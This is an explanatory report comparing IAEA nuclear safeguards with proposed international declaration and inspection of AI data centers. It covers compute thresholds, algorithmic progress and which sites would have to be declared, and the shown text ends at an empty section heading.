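# Nuclear safeguards as a model for declaring and inspecting AI data centers

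## What nuclear inspectors do and why the same is proposed for AI

Nuclear safeguards are the measures the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental organization, uses to check that states do not use declared nuclear material and facilities for weapons. Each state tells the agency what nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors visit the sites, take measurements and install cameras, and the agency publishes its conclusions each year. Since 2023, some AI executives, researchers and diplomats have proposed a similar system for AI, though no international agreement to create one exists yet. States would declare their largest data centers and the specialized chips inside them, and international inspectors would check that the declarations were true and that nobody was using the chips in ways the agreement prohibited.

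### Fissile material and the treaty built around it

A nuclear bomb works by a chain reaction. An atomic nucleus absorbs a neutron and splits, releasing energy and more neutrons, which split further nuclei. Fissile materials can sustain this reaction, and the two that matter most in practice are uranium-235 and plutonium-239. Natural uranium contains less than one percent uranium-235. Enrichment raises that share to between three and five percent for most power reactors and to around ninety percent for a typical weapon. Plutonium hardly occurs in nature. It forms inside reactors, and a state that wants it must separate it chemically from the spent fuel, which is called reprocessing.

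*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) gives two reasons why inspectors concentrate on nuclear material. Obtaining it is the hardest step in making a bomb, harder than design or assembly, and uranium and plutonium are unusually easy to track because they are rare and radioactive. But civilian nuclear power needs much the same material and equipment. Centrifuges that enrich uranium for fuel can be rearranged to enrich it for weapons. A ban on the material would have ended nuclear energy, so states agreed to forbid its use in weapons and to let inspectors check.

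The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which opened for signature in 1968 and came into force in 1970, sets out that bargain. It recognizes five states as having nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China. Every other party promises never to acquire them and accepts inspection by the IAEA, founded in 1957. Nearly every country has joined. Four states outside the treaty have built weapons, including North Korea, which joined and later left.

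### Declaration, inspection, conclusion

Inspectors work under comprehensive safeguards agreements, in which a state without nuclear weapons places all its nuclear material under IAEA checks. These agreements follow a model text that IAEA members negotiated soon after the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force. Under that text, safeguards are meant to detect diversion in good time and to deter it through the risk of early detection. Diversion means removing declared material for weapons or for an unknown purpose.

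When a safeguards agreement comes into force, the state sends the IAEA an initial report of all its nuclear material, along with design information for each facility, such as floor plans. Operators then keep a running balance of the material at each site, recording what enters, leaves and remains (material accountancy). The state reports these figures to the IAEA, which maintains its own inventory. Inspectors first check the initial report, then make routine inspections at agreed points in the declared facilities to compare the records with the material actually there.

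Much of the measuring is simple. Inspectors count items, use tape measures and tip cans to feel whether the weight is right, as Baker describes. To detect subtler cheating, such as taking a little material out of many cans, they use radiation detectors and send samples to laboratories. They put seals and cameras on stored material so that they don't have to recount it at every visit. They also compare buildings with the floor plans, both during and after construction, to check for undeclared rooms. If the information a state provides isn't enough for the agency to do its job, the agreement allows a special inspection, which can include places the state never listed.

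A duty to declare has some value even when a state lies, because the state must then give a detailed false account. Baker gives the example of Syria, which the IAEA concluded had very likely tried to build a secret reactor. Syria said it had bought large amounts of the mineral barite to shield hospital radiation rooms. But the shipping documents gave the purpose as acid filtration, and Syria had stopped the deliveries after the suspect building was destroyed.

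At the end of the cycle, the IAEA evaluates what it has collected and states a conclusion for each country. In 2024 it applied safeguards in 190 states and carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 facilities and other locations. The agency cannot punish anyone, but when it is unable to verify that a state has not diverted nuclear material, its Board of Governors, a group of member states, may report the case to the UN Security Council. *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* (Wasil, 2024) stresses that what happens next depends on governments.

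### The program beside the inspected one

Iraq joined the treaty in 1969. IAEA inspectors visited its Tuwaitha Nuclear Research Centre twice a year. Iraq had declared two research reactors, a small fuel fabrication laboratory and a store there. These facilities occupied little more than a quarter of the site, according to *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992), an account by one of the inspectors who later searched the country. The press had speculated for years about what happened in the rest of the site, but the agency had no hard information.

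In April 1991, after a coalition led by the United States had driven Iraq out of Kuwait, the Security Council ordered Iraq to declare everything usable for nuclear weapons and gave the IAEA the right to inspect any known or suspected nuclear site. Iraq denied having any weapons-usable material in its first declaration, but admitted to having some in a second declaration nine days later.

The first inspection team arrived in mid-May and soon located most of the material that had been under safeguards. At the height of the bombing, Iraqi staff had moved the irradiated, highly enriched fuel out of Tuwaitha and buried it in farmland, and they readily showed the inspectors where. The old accounts of the declared fuel therefore proved fairly accurate. But the suspect buildings had been stripped of equipment, and some had been wrecked further after the air raids. Debris from elsewhere had been spread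 over the traces, and records had been burned. At Tarmiya, a plant where Iraq claimed to make transformers, the team noticed a huge electrical supply and a large number of identical distribution cabinets, which did not fit that explanation.

Reconnaissance photographs then showed Iraqis digging up disc-shaped objects near Tuwaitha right after the team left. Veterans of the wartime American bomb project studied the team's pictures of Tarmiya. The discs turned out to be magnets for calutrons, machines that separate uranium isotopes by bending a beam of charged atoms in a magnetic field. The United States had abandoned the method decades earlier, and some commentators dismissed it as obsolete even after the discovery.

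A second team searched for the magnets. Iraqi authorities kept it out of a military camp for three days, and by then the equipment was gone. The inspectors traced it to another camp and arrived without notice. During the argument at the gate, two of them climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by a rear exit. Two more drove around through village markets, caught up with nearly a hundred heavy vehicles, some with their loads only half covered, and took photographs. According to a 1991 IAEA report, the team concluded from this evidence that Iraq had been running an undeclared enrichment program.

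On 7 July Iraq handed over a list that covered three methods of enrichment and work on separating plutonium. The list also revealed nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that Iraq had never reported. Some of the uranium was imported from Brazil, Niger and Portugal, and some was a by-product of phosphate fertilizer. In September another team, acting on intelligence, seized documents in central Baghdad that included a progress report on the design of a bomb.

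Routine safeguards contributed very little to the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear work, which required a military defeat, foreign intelligence and a right of entry that no safeguards agreement confers. Baute, who directed the IAEA's Iraq office, argues in *Timeline Iraq* (2004) that with the powers the agency gained later, inspectors would have prevented most of the secret work in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha. This claim is generous to the agency, since a government that expected inspectors in those buildings could have put more of the work elsewhere, as Iraq did at Tarmiya.

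### Correct and complete

Inspectors distinguish between a correct declaration, in which everything listed is as the state says, and a complete one, which leaves nothing out. They can test correctness by checking each item on the list, which is a finite task. Completeness depends on what exists in the rest of the country, so revisiting a listed reactor does little to establish it. Iraq's declaration was broadly correct about its reactor fuel but omitted a weapons program.

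The IAEA always had the legal right to look for nuclear material that a state had not declared. The model agreement covers all nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities, and its drafters had rejected a proposal to confine inspection to the material a state reported. But for twenty years the agency evaluated each declared facility separately and did not search for material elsewhere. Baute attributes this to a general belief that states that had joined the treaty intended to comply with it.

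Between 1991 and 1993 the Board of Governors confirmed that the agency must verify both properties. When North Korea refused access to information and two additional sites in 1993, the Board reported the country to the Security Council. In 1997 the Board approved the Additional Protocol, a voluntary supplement that widens what a state declares and where inspectors may go.

The annual conclusions now reflect the distinction. For 2024, the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material had remained in peaceful use in 75 states, each with both a comprehensive agreement and the Protocol. For 61 other states with both, it could vouch only for declared material because it was still evaluating possible undeclared activity. It also vouched only for declared material in 31 states without the Protocol. Fifteen states, most of them with little nuclear activity, received no conclusion because they still used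 an outdated form of simplified agreement. The five recognized weapon states volunteer facilities, and the agency reports only on those it selects. This group includes the United States and China, the two countries with the most AI chips.

The figures for 2025 were much the same, but the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) notes that the IAEA could draw no conclusion about material previously declared at several Iranian facilities because Iran did not cooperate. Even a declaration that was correct when made goes out of date if inspectors cannot return to check it.

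Baker finds that the older arrangement repeatedly failed to detect secret facilities, but finds no known major failure of the system in states with both a comprehensive agreement and the Protocol. This record can't rule out undetected failures, because a program that nobody has discovered would not appear in it.

### Chips, training and inference

In the proposals for AI, AI chips take the place of fissile material. These are processors built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. The most common type is the graphics processing unit (GPU), originally designed to draw images, which performs many multiplications and additions at once. A large AI data center holds tens of thousands of AI chips or more, wired together so that they can work on one problem, along with the power supply and cooling they need.

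Analysts measure computing work in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation. To add up the capacity of different chips, they convert it into H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing capacity of one H100, a data center GPU from the American company Nvidia. An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second at a precision common in training. Ten thousand H100s running at 40 percent of that speed for 90 days would perform about 3 × 10^25 FLOP.

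An AI model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training sets these weights. In the first stage, the model predicts the next fragment of text across an enormous collection, and after each batch of predictions the training software adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model attempts tasks such as math or programming problems, a person or a program scores the attempts, and the software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Inference means running a trained model to answer questions or do work. Much of reinforcement learning is also inference, because the model has to produce attempts before they can be scored.

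Advanced AI needs algorithms, data and skilled people as well as chips. Anyone who has the algorithms or data can copy them, and people can change employers. Advocates of inspection treat computing power as the input to control because chips are physical objects that fill buildings, draw electricity and come from a small number of factories. Baker limits the nuclear comparison to training on industrial quantities of specialized chips because verification looks relatively tractable there. A rule of the kind Baker has in mind would halt the training of a large model once it reached a set score on an objective test of its ability to mount cyberattacks.

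The advocates' strongest argument is the supply chain for AI chips. Brundage, in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, considers it much easier to monitor than the nuclear one, because there is only one TSMC and one ASML but nine nuclear powers. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures most of the world's advanced AI chips, and ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only maker of the machines that print their finest circuits. The comparison is uneven because it sets companies that supply an input against countries that have already built the weapon. Still, the concentration of the chip supply chain does help with monitoring, though more for chips that TSMC has yet to make than for those it has already shipped.

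The computing power needed for a given AI capability falls as algorithms improve, whereas a kilogram of highly enriched uranium remains equally useful to a bomb-maker from year to year. Baker accepts that any threshold for computing power would therefore need updating.

### One name for several proposals

The comparison with the IAEA became widely known in May 2023 through *Governance of superintelligence*, a short statement by three leaders of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. They expected the world eventually to need "something like an IAEA" for any project above a certain threshold of capability or of resources such as computing power. The agency would inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. They thought that tracking computing power and energy use gave some hope that the idea could work.

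Three weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres backed the proposal (Reuters, *UN chief backs idea of global AI watchdog like nuclear agency*, 2023). By the autumn of 2026, twenty countries and the European Union, but not the United States or China, had asked the UN for a watchdog that could verify compliance, according to *Twenty nations ask the UN to referee the AI frontier* (Linford, 2026).

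People who call for an "IAEA for AI" do not all want the same institution. Wasil lists four of the IAEA's jobs that proposals for AI have borrowed, which are setting safety standards, monitoring and inspection, coordinating the response to emergencies, and sharing information. Some versions add distributing AI's benefits, much as the IAEA promotes peaceful nuclear technology. Brundage reduces the idea to access and credibility. Inspectors would know where the biggest data centers are, check that chips are not going missing and that nobody is carrying model weights out on a thumb drive, and audit the AI systems there against agreed standards. Nearly everyone would also have to trust the inspectors to report only facts.

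OpenAI's version goes further than nuclear safeguards do. A safeguards inspector does not certify that a reactor is safe to run, and the IAEA cannot order a state to switch one off. An agency that judged models and limited their release would be closer to a licensing authority. Standards, emergency lines and shared research could exist without anyone having the right to enter a building. Inspection is the most specific part of the nuclear precedent and the part that a proposal for AI can borrow from most.

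### The argument in six premises

Declaring and inspecting nuclear material works fairly well, and the same approach would work for AI data centers if they met six conditions.

1. The dangerous activity needs a measurable amount of a controllable input. A bomb takes some number of kilograms of fissile material; the corresponding claim is that a dangerous model takes some number of FLOP, and therefore many chips running for a long time.
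2. States can list the sites that hold the input. They already do so for reactors, enrichment plants and stores, and would do so for data centers above some size.
3. Inspectors can count the stock. They would need to establish that the chips on the list are present, and that they are the chips the list describes.
4. Inspectors can check how a site uses its stock. For AI this means workload verification: checking what computation a set of chips is performing or has performed, preferably without exposing the owner's secrets.
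5. Inspectors can find and visit secret sites. Here the target is the undeclared data center, one that a state should have declared under an agreement and did not.
6. States will accept all this, and will act when inspectors report a violation.

The argument needs all of them. In Iraq, the first four held reasonably well at declared facilities throughout the 1980s, but the weapons program still grew because the fifth did not hold.

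Baker is cautiously hopeful about the whole set. The foreseeable problems of verification would be no greater than those states have managed before if engineers develop secure and affordable ways to inspect chips without exposing private data, and if governments start with a limited system they can expand quickly. The first condition remained unmet at the end of 2026. In the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, judges that the technical tools are not ready for deployment, and that a treaty to pause training would therefore probably mean, for now, shutting data centers down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Such a treaty would make the fourth premise much easier to satisfy, since inspectors can confirm that a data center is switched off without learning anything about what its chips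 had been computing.

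## How much material, or how many chips, it takes to matter

To plan its inspections, the IAEA has to decide how large a loss of nuclear material would matter and how soon a state could make a bomb from it. Inspectors of AI data centers would also need a quantity and a deadline. They could calculate these only if a dangerous model takes a measurable amount of computing, which is the first premise of the argument.

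### Eight kilograms, one month

A significant quantity is roughly the amount of nuclear material at which inspectors cannot rule out that a state could make one bomb. The 2022 edition of the IAEA's safeguards glossary sets it at 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, which is uranium with at least 20 percent uranium-235. That is about 28 kilograms of uranium at 90 percent enrichment, or 125 kilograms at 20 percent. Uranium below 20 percent must be enriched further before it can be used in a bomb, and its significant quantity is 75 kilograms of uranium-235, roughly the amount in ten tonnes of natural uranium. The figures allow for material a bomb-maker would lose in processing, so they differ from critical masses, the smallest amounts that can sustain a chain reaction.

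The deadline depends on the form of the material. Plutonium metal needs little more than shaping, whereas plutonium in spent reactor fuel needs chemical separation behind heavy shielding. The IAEA estimates a conversion time for each form, on the pessimistic assumption that the state has already built the necessary plants, tested its methods and made the rest of the bomb. The IAEA's timeliness goals, listed in the 2001 edition of its glossary, are target times for detecting a diversion and roughly follow the conversion times.

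| Material | Time to convert into bomb parts | Timeliness goal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | One month |
| The same, as oxides and other compounds | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| The same, in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 3–12 months | One year |

The significant quantity determines how thoroughly inspectors check a facility. They do enough to conclude that nobody has removed that much material since the last full stocktaking. In a store with 800 kilograms of plutonium, that means detecting a 1 percent loss. The 2001 glossary sets the standard probability of catching such a loss at 90 percent where the agency wants high assurance and 20 percent where it accepts low assurance. The timeliness goal determines how often inspectors visit to guard against a sudden removal, which is about monthly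 for separated plutonium but once a year for natural uranium. The full stocktaking guards against a slow removal.

The agency may relax the deadlines in a state where it has found no sign of undeclared nuclear activity, because such a state probably has no secret plant for converting diverted material. It now plans inspections for each state by working out the routes that state could take to a bomb, but each route still ends at one significant quantity.

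The physicist Thomas Cochran and other critics argue that the quantities are too high. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki in 1945 contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium, and a skilled designer can build one with less. The deadlines can also be criticized as too long. By the IAEA's own figures, a state that took plutonium metal the day after a monthly inspection could finish making bomb parts within ten days, almost three weeks before the inspectors returned.

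States report plutonium to the gram, and diverting any amount to weapons breaks the agreement, even if it is less than a significant quantity. If the official figure for a significant quantity is too high, inspectors look less closely than they should, but diverting smaller amounts is still illegal.

### The same calculation for chips

The AI counterpart of a significant quantity is the number of chips that could complete a forbidden training run within a given time. To find it, one divides the size of the run by the work that one chip can do in that time:

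chips = total FLOP ÷ (FLOP per second per chip × utilization × seconds)

Utilization is the share of a chip's top speed that it achieves in practice. An H100 with a top speed of 10^15 FLOP per second and 40 percent utilization performs about 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP in 90 days. A run of 10^26 FLOP therefore takes about 32,000 H100s for 90 days, and a run of 10^24 takes about 320.

Unlike the plutonium in a bomb, chips are not used up by a training run, so a developer can use fewer of them for longer. A run of 10^26 operations would take 64,000 chips for 45 days, or about 8,000 for a year. An agreement that sets a significant number of chips must therefore also fix a period. If the period is short, a violator can stay under the threshold by training slowly on fewer chips. A longer period makes this harder, but it also means that smaller groups of chips count as significant.

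Large sites make the deadlines hard to meet. A site with 100,000 H100s would finish a run of 10^26 operations in 29 days and a run of 10^24 in about seven hours, if software could spread the work efficiently over the chips. Monthly visits, which suffice for most plutonium stores, would catch the larger run only near its end. To catch the smaller one, inspectors would need equipment that monitors the chips continuously, or records that the operator can't falsify.

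A limit on training also has a legal role that the significant quantity lacks. The nuclear agreement forbids diversion of any amount, and inspectors use the 8-kilogram figure only to decide how hard to look. An agreement that banned training runs above 10^26 FLOP would use that number to define the offense. If the number were too high, a developer could train a dangerous model openly and with the inspectors' approval.

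Any threshold for AI training would also be a guess, whereas engineers know what a bomb requires because several states have built them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a 2025 paper by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP. The institute is a nonprofit that wants to stop the development of AI much more capable than people. The paper acknowledges that nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous abilities, and it sets a low limit for that reason. Some models that anyone can already download exceed the limit, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train.

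### A fixed quantity and a shrinking one

The IAEA's 2001 and 2022 glossaries list the same significant quantities and conversion times. The quantities can stay fixed because they depend on properties of atomic nuclei, such as how readily uranium-235 splits when a neutron hits it and how many neutrons it then releases. A better design can reduce the amount needed by compressing the material more or reflecting escaping neutrons back into it, so critics can argue over a few kilograms, but no design changes the nuclei. Most of the technical progress that worries inspectors has been in producing the material. A modern centrifuge plant can make 25 kilograms of uranium-235 far more easily than Iraq's calutrons could have, but a bomb still needs about the same amount.

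In AI, better algorithms and data reduce the required amount itself. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast this happens. They took 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 standard tests and fitted them to a single scale of capability. They then described each model's capability C with the formula

C = k log F + b

where F is its training FLOP, k is the benefit of more computing, and b is the quality of the algorithms. To measure k, they compared models of different sizes within three families of Llama models, from the American company Meta. Each family used one training method, so the differences within it came mainly from computing. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The computing needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), which is about six.

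The estimate is very uncertain because it depends heavily on k, and the three families gave such different values of k that the annual factor could be anywhere from 1 to 50. The researchers got a factor of about nine when they followed the models with the best algorithms instead of those with the highest capability. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) uses an earlier estimate of about three. The table applies each rate to the 32,000 H100s that can complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days.

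| Annual fall in computing needed | H100s after one year | H100s after two years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (low end of the range) | 32,000 | 32,000 |
| 3 times (earlier estimate) | 10,700 | 3,600 |
| 6 times (central estimate) | 5,400 | 900 |
| 9 times (best algorithms) | 3,600 | 400 |
| 50 times (high end of the range) | 640 | 13 |

At the central rate, a model that required a very large data center could be trained on 900 chips two years later. The 320 chips needed for a run of 10^24 would fall to about nine, one more than a standard server holds. These projections assume that algorithms improve equally at every scale, which Ho and colleagues lacked the data to test. They also describe a fixed level of ability. Developers with the most chips can use the same improvements to build more capable models, so the most advanced models may still need enormous data centers. In that case, a limit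 on computing would still restrain the leading developers after it no longer kept everyone else from acquiring an older but still dangerous capability.

The shrinkage is counted in H100-equivalents, so it doesn't include the gains in computing per dollar from new chips. Scher and Thiergart put that improvement at about 1.3 times a year. Together with a sixfold annual gain from algorithms, it would cut the cost of a given capability almost eightfold each year.

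In December 2026, Kaplan, chief science officer of the American AI company Anthropic, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including reinforcement learning. Some of the models under that figure were among the most capable anywhere when they appeared. Public estimates of training compute had typically been too high, which suggests that inspectors could not safely infer the size of a training run from the quality of the resulting model.

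backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls the disclosure bad news for agreements that rely on verifying computing, because chips outside the monitored sites might soon be enough to do harm. A reply to the post notes that the statement covers most of the year's models, and that the largest, such as Mythos and Fable, may have used more. That is a fair correction, but a ban set at 10^26 would still have allowed most of that year's Claude models.

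### Lowering the limit over time

The usual reply, which Baker also gives, is that governments can revise the limit. Scher and colleagues provide for changes both during negotiations and after their agreement takes effect. When Anthropic supported SB 53, a California law on AI safety, it described 10^26 FLOP as a starting point for regulation. But since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25, according to its co-founder Sam McCandlish, whose remarks the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

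At a sixfold annual gain, a tenfold cut offsets about fifteen months of progress. A treaty body would have to make such a cut almost every year, relying on an estimate of progress that ranges from no change to fiftyfold. The nuclear precedent isn't encouraging, since the IAEA left its quantities unchanged for two decades while critics called them too high. Governments would also have to agree to each cut, which would bring more of their own companies and universities under inspection.

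The IAEA can use the same threshold, 8 kilograms of plutonium, for every state because no state's plutonium is several times more potent than another's. A common limit on chips would have to cover developers who may use them with different efficiency. McCandlish believes that Anthropic trains its models more efficiently than its competitors do, though he cannot see their data. If he is right, Anthropic can do more with 10,000 chips than another company can, and a developer with a secret improvement could reach a forbidden capability while staying under the legal limit.

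Lower limits are also harder to enforce. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, call the limit at which a method of enforcement stops working its "enforcement breaking point". They expect tracking new chips and monitoring known ones to keep working fairly well as the limit falls, because inspectors deal with each chip individually. The search for hidden sites fails first, because a smaller data center looks more like any other building.

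Scher and colleagues try to prevent the problem with very low limits. They would forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s would need about five years to complete a run of 10^24 FLOP, but after two years of sixfold annual gains, they could match the capability of that run in 50 days.

The draft agreement therefore also restricts research into better algorithms. If that worked, the number of chips it takes to matter would stay nearly constant, as physics keeps the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb. But inspectors would have to find out what researchers were working on through interviews and whistleblowers, because counting chips would reveal little about it. A limit on computing might itself slow this research, because researchers need chips to test new methods. The sixfold estimate comes from years in which companies could run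 as many experiments as they could afford, so it may overstate progress under a treaty. McCandlish expects AI systems to take over more of the research on algorithms, which would speed up progress.

Lowering the limit over time can keep it useful for some years, particularly if governments start while a forbidden training run still needs tens of thousands of chips. But this can't work indefinitely, because the limit would eventually fall to amounts of hardware too small and too common to inspect.

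### Capability from outside the main training run

A limit of this kind works best when a model gets most of its ability from one long training run, and this has become less true. Kaplan discusses pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training and doesn't account for reinforcement learning. In his figures, as summarized in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), OpenAI's models GPT-4o and o1 had the same loss, about 0.904, but o1 scored 142.5 on an index of capability and GPT-4o only 127. GPT-4.5 predicted text considerably better than either, with a loss of 0.876, but scored 137, below o1.

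The difference is that o1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. Developers train models to do this with reinforcement learning. After the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score on a similar index kept by the research group Epoch AI rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models.

An agreement can include reinforcement learning in each model's total, as Anthropic did, but it must still deal with people who download the weights of a model someone else trained and pay only for the additional training. Scher and colleagues propose a separate ban on such training above 10^23 FLOP, which 32 H100s could complete in 90 days. The chips would spend much of that time on inference, so inspectors might struggle to distinguish the training from an ordinary commercial service.

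Developers can also train a small model on the answers of a larger one, a method called distillation. The small model acquires some of the larger one's ability with much less computing. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimate of algorithmic progress because the final training run doesn't include all the computing used to make them. An inspector who checked only that run would undercount the computing for the same reason.

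The computing a model uses after training is even harder to include. A reasoning model can do better on a difficult task if its owner lets it work longer, and Ho and colleagues note that test scores often depend on how much computing a model is allowed to use for its answers. The owner can decide this long after a lawful training run has ended, so a limit on training FLOP can't cover it. The same model might be harmless on ten chips but dangerous on ten thousand.

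### No agreed unit

Koopmanschap and Barten looked at eight sets of proposals for international agreements on AI and found that four specify limits on computing. One is the draft by Scher and colleagues. The other three, all from 2025, are *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*. The last column of the table shows how many H100s it would take to reach each ban's limit in 90 days.

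| Proposal | Training banned above (FLOP) | Licensed or monitored above (FLOP) | H100s for 90 days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | 10^22 | 320 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | None given | 3,200 |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 | 10^25 | 320,000 |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | 10^25 | 320,000 |

The strictest and loosest proposed bans differ by a factor of a thousand, partly because they have different aims. Scher and colleagues want to halt progress, while the two looser proposals would license much of what falls below their bans. Nuclear experts also disagree about the significant quantity, but by a much smaller factor, and they all measure it in kilograms.

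Two of the proposals also limit the speed of computing. Miotti and colleagues would ban anything faster than 10^19 FLOP per second, the top speed of 10,000 H100s. At 40 percent utilization, chips at that limit would take about eight years to reach the same proposal's cap of 10^27 total FLOP, so in practice the speed limit would constrain developers more than the cap. Aguirre's speed limit is ten times higher, and chips at that limit would reach 10^27 FLOP in less than ten months at the same utilization.

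Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, propose limiting all the computing a company uses to make its AI more capable, rather than limiting each training run. The limit would cover reinforcement learning and failed experiments as well as the final run, which fits the way companies now develop models much better. It would also require a standard definition of work that improves capability, and companies would have a strong incentive to relabel such work as something else. Westover and Sheffield would rather count too much than too little. The simplest rule they consider, which counts everything an AI company does, would be the easiest to check, but safety research and serving customers would also count against the limit.

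## Which sites would have to be declared

The IAEA oversees uranium, a common material that hospitals keep in radiation shields and universities keep in laboratories, without inspecting every site that has some. Safeguards agreements sort holdings by type and amount, so a reactor gets regular inspections and shielding gets very few. This weakens a common objection to inspecting AI chips, that they are ordinary commercial goods whereas plutonium is rare and closely guarded. The second premise, that states can list the sites that hold the input, depends on whether governments could sort data centers as safeguards agreements sort nuclear holdings.

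### Facilities and smaller locations

The IAEA's model agreement defines a nuclear facility by its type or by how much nuclear material it uses. Reactors, enrichment plants, reprocessing plants, fuel factories and separate stores all count, as does any other place that customarily uses more than one effective kilogram, a unit that weights material by its usefulness for a bomb. One effective kilogram equals one kilogram of plutonium, 625 kilograms of uranium enriched to 4 percent, or ten tonnes of natural uranium. Any other place that customarily uses one effective kilogram or less is a "location outside facilities", and the state reports it in much less detail.

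The H100-equivalent could do for an AI agreement what the effective kilogram does for nuclear safeguards, since both count unlike items in a single unit. The definition by type is harder to copy, because an enrichment plant can't easily pass for anything else, while an AI data center looks much like any other. *Compute at Scale*, a survey of the data center industry (Pilz and Heim, 2023), notes that one building may house both AI and ordinary internet services, and that it is hard to tell an AI cluster from a general-purpose one without knowing which hardware is inside. An agreement would therefore have to define a declarable site by its chips, and inspectors might have to enter a building to learn whether it had to be declared. A site could also become declarable in an afternoon if a customer installed a few racks of chips.

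### Design information

For each facility, the state gives the IAEA design information, which covers the plant's location, purpose and capacity, the layout of its main equipment, and the route nuclear material takes through it. The IAEA compares the building with these plans, a process called design information verification. Baker explains that this makes it harder to build a plant where violations are easy to hide. It also lets the agency plan its inspections around the real layout.

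A data center's building plans would show which rooms hold chips. Baker suggests that inspectors also search rooms that supposedly hold none, look for rooms missing from the plans, and watch the exits so that nobody can move chips away before inspectors reach them. Cameras and microphones could detect construction work between visits.

A site's power and cooling capacity would limit how many chips it could run. Pilz and Heim calculate that a 20-megawatt data center could run about 16,000 H100s, because a server with eight of them draws up to 10.2 kilowatts. If the operator of such a site declared only 8,000, inspectors would want to know what the remaining power was for. This limit applies to only one generation of chips. Newer chips do more computing with the same electricity, so an operator who refitted the building would have to declare it again.

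The network layout matters because the chips in an ordinary training run constantly exchange results. A wiring plan shows which chips have links fast enough to work together on one problem. The declaration would also have to name the operator, the building's owner, the chips' owners and any tenants, which may all be different companies.

Deciding when sites must be declared is also difficult. The IAEA once asked for design information 180 days before nuclear material arrived at a new plant. Since 1992 it has asked for it as soon as a state decides to build. Iran refuses to apply the newer rule, and in November 2026 the agency complained that Iran had neither admitted inspectors to one enrichment plant nor shown them its plans, according to CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Early notice would matter even more for data centers, because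 they can be built quickly. In 2024 the American company xAI turned a disused factory in Memphis into a site with 100,000 AI chips in 122 days, by its own account. If declarations were due 180 days after construction began, the site would have been running before it had to be declared. A better rule would require a declaration when the operator orders the chips or applies for a power connection.

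### Exemptions, small holdings and destroyed chips

Countries with very little nuclear material can sign a small quantities protocol, which suspends most of the duties in the model safeguards agreement. The original version suspended even the initial report and routine inspections, so the IAEA had to trust that a state still qualified. In 2005 the IAEA's Board of Governors restored both requirements and closed the protocol to states planning a nuclear facility, but each existing user had to accept the change separately. Two decades later some still had not, and the IAEA draws no conclusion about those states. Saudi Arabia kept the original version while it was building its first research reactor, and gave it up only at the end of 2024.

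Most countries have few AI chips, so a short declaration form would spare them much paperwork. Experience with nuclear safeguards suggests that a country should automatically lose the short form when an operator there orders a large cluster, and that inspectors should have the right to visit from the beginning. Both conditions matter because a country can import tens of thousands of chips much faster than it can build a reactor.

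Exemptions apply to material, not to countries. A state may ask the IAEA to exempt up to one kilogram of plutonium, for example, or ten tonnes of natural uranium. The limit applies to the country's total, so a state can't escape inspection by dividing a large stock into many small ones. States still report exempt material. The *Draft Handbook for Sites*, a guide to American reporting under the Additional Protocol, lists one form for exempted holdings and two for material on which safeguards have ended.

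Safeguards on nuclear material end when the agency determines that the material is used up, too diluted for any nuclear use, or practically impossible to recover. Facilities leave the list on similar terms. Under regulations that the UK government drafted in 2026, a plant would count as decommissioned only after it had permanently stopped operating and the operator had removed the nuclear material.

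Destroying a chip is simpler than making plutonium irrecoverable, since an industrial shredder will do it. Obsolete chips are a harder case because they still work when owners replace them with ones that are cheaper to run. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues counts broken and surplus chips as working ones until inspectors certify their destruction, and bans the resale of parts without permission. Baker mentions storing retired chips instead until they are no longer useful. That would be risky if algorithms kept improving.

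### The sixteen-chip rule

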